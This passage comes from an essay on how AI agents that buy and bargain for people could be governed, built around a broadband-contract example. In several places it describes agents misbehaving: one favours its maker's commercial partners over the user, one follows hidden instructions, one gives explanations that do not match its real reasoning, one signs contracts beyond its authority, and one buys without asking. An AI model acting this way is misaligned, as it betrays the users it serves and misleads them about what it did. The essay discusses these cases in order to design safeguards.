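A reader of Ball's post suggested that agents keep a record of what they are allowed to do, and that the other side check it before dealing with them. The provider would then have seen the one-year limit and could not claim to have been misled. But the record should leave out the $60 limit, because the customer needs to keep it private.

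Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar responsible for the American Law Institute's standard restatement of agency law, does not think an AI agent is an agent in the legal sense. According to Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), DeMott regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and its ability to act independently makes no legal difference. Ball also calls AI agents tools, so the two may often agree that the user is responsible. But if agency law does not apply, Ball's exception for wild violations needs another basis, and the customer might have to rely on consumer or product-liability law.

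### Limits built into the software

Desai and Riedl also treat AI agents as tools, and use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They would rely on other software to block unwanted actions, rather than on threatening the agent with punishment. An agent usually buys something by sending a request through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. In one of their examples, a historian asks an agent for a rare book and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have pushed the price to $24 million, as happened with a book about flies on Amazon in 2011. The agent tries to buy the book, but the historian's card company declines the payment. Banks can also send alerts and reverse payments, and shops can refuse agents that cause too many reversals.

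These safeguards work best against large or unusual purchases, and a $59 broadband bill is neither. They can still alert customers to smaller mistakes. When a Washington Post reporter tested OpenAI's Operator, it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking first. The reporter learned of the purchase from a credit-card notification. A notification of the first broadband payment would show the price, but probably not the contract length or the cheaper offer.

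Desai and Riedl concede that current software does not ensure loyalty. An agent with a budget of $450 might buy a record player for $350 when an identical one costs $300 elsewhere, because the agent's maker earns a commission from the more expensive shop. AI companies commonly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but this agent would still count as helpful because it bought the record player within budget. OpenAI's published rules from February 2025 also ranked platform and developer instructions above the user's, so a hidden instruction could make an agent favour a partner. Desai and Riedl would add loyalty and disclosure to the aims of training. They also suggest that companies could gain some legal protection by passing rigorous tests, such as tests for conflicts of interest.

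They would also have agents explain their plans before doing anything irreversible. If the broadband agent had said it was about to sign for two years with a partner, the customer could have stopped it. But a disloyal agent could leave out the partnership, and Desai and Riedl warn that an AI system's explanation may not match how it made its choice. The customer would be safer if the provider also sent the contract directly to them and waited for their approval.

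### Rules that a community writes

Online communities usually depend on whoever runs the server, and members often have no way to remove that person. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider distinguishes two ways of making decisions in such a community. A fixed procedure, such as counting votes, always gives the same result from the same inputs. Judgement, such as a moderator's ruling, can take context into account but is harder to predict. Most systems of government use both, with fixed procedures for elections and judgement in legislative debates.

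Schneider used to think communities should run on fixed software to which members could add parts, such as a referendum on removing an administrator. But such software proved hard to build, people found ways to obey its rules while defeating their purpose, and complicated systems gave more power to technical experts. Schneider now reluctantly sees promise in having an AI agent run a community according to a constitution that the members write in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which reads more like an essay than a list of commands, partly inspired this idea. A community's constitution could also contain fixed rules, such as the share of votes needed to amend it or to overrule the agent.

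Suppose 200 households buy broadband together, and their constitution lets their agent sign contracts of up to a year but requires a vote for anything longer. If the agent misreads the constitution and signs a two-year contract without a vote, the members can overrule or replace it, but they may still be bound by the contract. They could reduce that risk by having their bank refuse any long-term commitment without a recorded vote, so that the most important limit doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

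The households would keep more control than customers who can only accept or reject a provider's terms. But a platform that hosts many communities could limit what they put in their constitutions, and the model has its own biases. Schneider hopes a carefully written constitution could compensate for those biases. Communities could test for them by giving the agent the same dispute with only the members' names or opinions changed.

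### Rules about which agents people may send

How well an agent bargains depends partly on the agent it faces. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, therefore propose a mediator, such as a platform, that influences which agents people send. In their example, two players use agents to bargain over a contract. Each can choose an expensive model or a cheap one, and player 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Expensive models and the tool both increase the surplus, but the tool also gives player 2 more bargaining power. Each cell below lists player 1's gain after costs, then player 2's.

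| | Player 1: expensive model | Player 1: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2: expensive model | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Player 2: cheap model | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Player 2: expensive model and tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Player 2: cheap model and tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Whatever the other player chooses, player 1 does best with the cheap model, and player 2 does best with the cheap model and the tool. Each gains 3.90, for a total of 7.80. Both would gain more with expensive models and no tool, but neither has a reason to choose that alone. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, and players 1 and 2 gain 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table, but player 2 gains 0.05 less than without the ban.

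If player 2 is the broadband customer, the ban takes away the tool that would have shown that $59 was a bad price. The customer's share of the total falls from 50% to about 45%, so the customer loses relative influence. Player 1 gains 0.72 and could easily compensate the customer, but the ban does not require this. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could be required to leave nobody worse off, and this ban would fail that test without compensation. They chose the formulas behind these numbers for illustration, so the example shows only that a ban can increase the total.

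They then used data from bargaining games between 13 language models. When they restricted both sides to Google's Gemini models, leaving out one old version, the total gain rose by about 11%. If the old version stayed on the list, the result could be worse than with no restriction. Rewarding both sides for using recommended models raised the total by almost 30%, and the rewards cost about 10% of the original total. A platform that sells its own models could use either method to shut out competitors. Neither method would reveal a bad contract or undo one after the agents had signed it.

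### Proof of what agents agreed

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes a British public research programme to build tools that let agents deal with one another securely. It repeats Krier's example of delivery trucks that pay residents to use their street. The tools would help an agent turn its user's vague wishes into a precise policy, negotiate with other agents, choose a secure way to carry out the deal, and give the user a verifiable report. The programme leaves it to others to make agents capable and loyal, and expects to make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" ones.

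A precise policy could stop the broadband agent from signing for more than twelve months, and a verified report could show the customer which offers the agent had received. But if the agent never asked the cheaper provider for an offer, even an accurate report would not tell the customer about the $49 line. Proof that the agent followed its policy also does not show that the policy matched what the customer wanted.

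ARIA also wants agents to be able to prove that they have limited their own options. Both sides could then more easily use Schelling's strategy of sending a stubborn delegate, so more bargains might end in deadlock. Another planned tool could help people keep control of their data by letting a lender prove that it had deleted an applicant's financial history after making a decision. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also proposes giving agents permanent identities, so that one with a bad record could not start again under a new name.

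ARIA is putting nearly £50 million into the programme. It plans to open a test site, the Arena, in early 2027. Agents there will run small businesses that sell real products, while other teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses. This should test the tools more thoroughly than a demonstration in which everyone cooperates.

### Who writes the rules and who interprets them

Many of these proposals could be combined. A law-following agent could have a spending limit, for example, and give its user a verified report.

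| Proposal | Who writes the rules | What they limit | How they are enforced | Influence they mainly protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krier's layers | Legislatures and courts, then providers, then users | Crimes, then whatever the provider disallows | Courts, and users who switch provider | Outcome influence |
| *Law-Following AI* | Legislatures and courts | Unlawful acts, even on the principal's orders | Design requirements, checks before use, and liability | Citizens' relative influence against the state |
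| Dean Ball's agency law | Judges and arbitrators | Acts far outside the agent's job | Claims after the event | Outcome influence |
| Desai and Riedl's software limits | Engineers, banks and AI companies | Spending, access and conflicts of interest | Blocked payments, alerts and training | Outcome influence and retained control |
| Schneider's constitutional agents | Members of a community | What the community's agent may do | The agent itself, and votes to overrule it | Retained control |
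| Madmon and Tennenholtz's mediators | A platform or other mediator | Which agents people send | Bans, payments and recommendations | The players' combined outcomes |
| ARIA's tools | Users and the parties they deal with | Acts outside an agreed policy | Cryptography and secure hardware | Retained control |

Whoever writes the rules can use them to keep others out. If a government let only approved agents make purchases and approval cost $1 million, a large platform could pay, but a small company with a more loyal agent might not be able to. Providers' terms of service raise a similar problem, because users accept them with a click and have no part in writing them. Switching providers does not help if every large provider's terms let it favour its partners. A law would then have to ban such terms, but companies can lobby over that law too.

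AI may also interpret many of the rules. For example, an agent may have to decide whether a twelve-month contract that renews automatically counts as "no longer than a year". Judges could disagree about this, whereas an agent with a million users might make the same mistake for all of them. Its developer could also correct the mistake for everyone at once, if somebody noticed it. A second copy of the same model would be a poor check because it would probably misread the rule in the same way. A person or an independent body, such as the jury that retailers' agents could consult, needs to decide disputed cases.

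Alerts, reports and votes work only if people respond to them, and few of Habermolt's users ever corrected their agents. A rule that stops an agent from committing a customer for two years protects even a customer who never opens the agent's messages.

However, strict limits can make an agent less useful. Suppose a provider offers a two-year contract at $45 a month that the customer may leave for free after a year. Because of the one-year limit, the agent has to choose the $49 line instead, which costs the customer $48 more in the first year for no benefit. An agent that could ask for an exception would avoid this loss, but it would have to interrupt the customer. *Law-Following AI* similarly allows some legal risk, because an agent that avoided every possible violation would be much less useful. But the agent would then have to judge how much risk is acceptable, which returns some of the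 discretion that the rules took away.

### The law in late 2026

Much of the law that applies to the broadband contract is older than today's AI agents. Under the US E-Sign Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if electronic agents made it, provided their actions are legally attributable to the person it binds. The Act does not specify when an agent's mistake is attributable to its user. American law does not hold the agent itself responsible, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, considers this lack of responsibility the main problem with agents that can spend money. The customer would have to claim against a company instead, and PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes who is liable to consumers as a wide-open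 question.

Courts have begun to answer parts of that question case by case, much as Ball wanted. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline liable. The decision makes it harder for a company to deny responsibility for its chatbot, but does not settle who pays when a customer's agent signs a bad contract with someone else.

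The spending limits, alerts and payment reversals that Desai and Riedl describe already exist. But a bank might refuse to reverse the broadband payments because the customer gave the agent permission to pay. EU law gives consumers a stronger remedy by letting them withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason. A customer who noticed the problem in time could leave the two-year contract without proving that the agent had done anything wrong. US consumers have no general right to withdraw from online purchases.

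The EU has also considered something close to law-following AI. A draft of the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers of models with systemic risk should consider. That would place a duty on the developer rather than the agent, and considering a risk is much less demanding than building an agent that refuses unlawful orders.

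Two American proposals from the summer of 2026 would go further. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. That duty would cover the ignored $49 offer, which a spending limit cannot, but the customer would still need a way to find out about the offer. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that Delaware has proposed a new kind of corporate entity for AI agents. Desai and Riedl warn that treating software as an independent agent could help companies limit their own liability. If the broadband agent belonged to a separate entity with no money, the customer could win a claim for $240 and still collect nothing, unless the law required the entity to hold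 insurance or made its owner pay.
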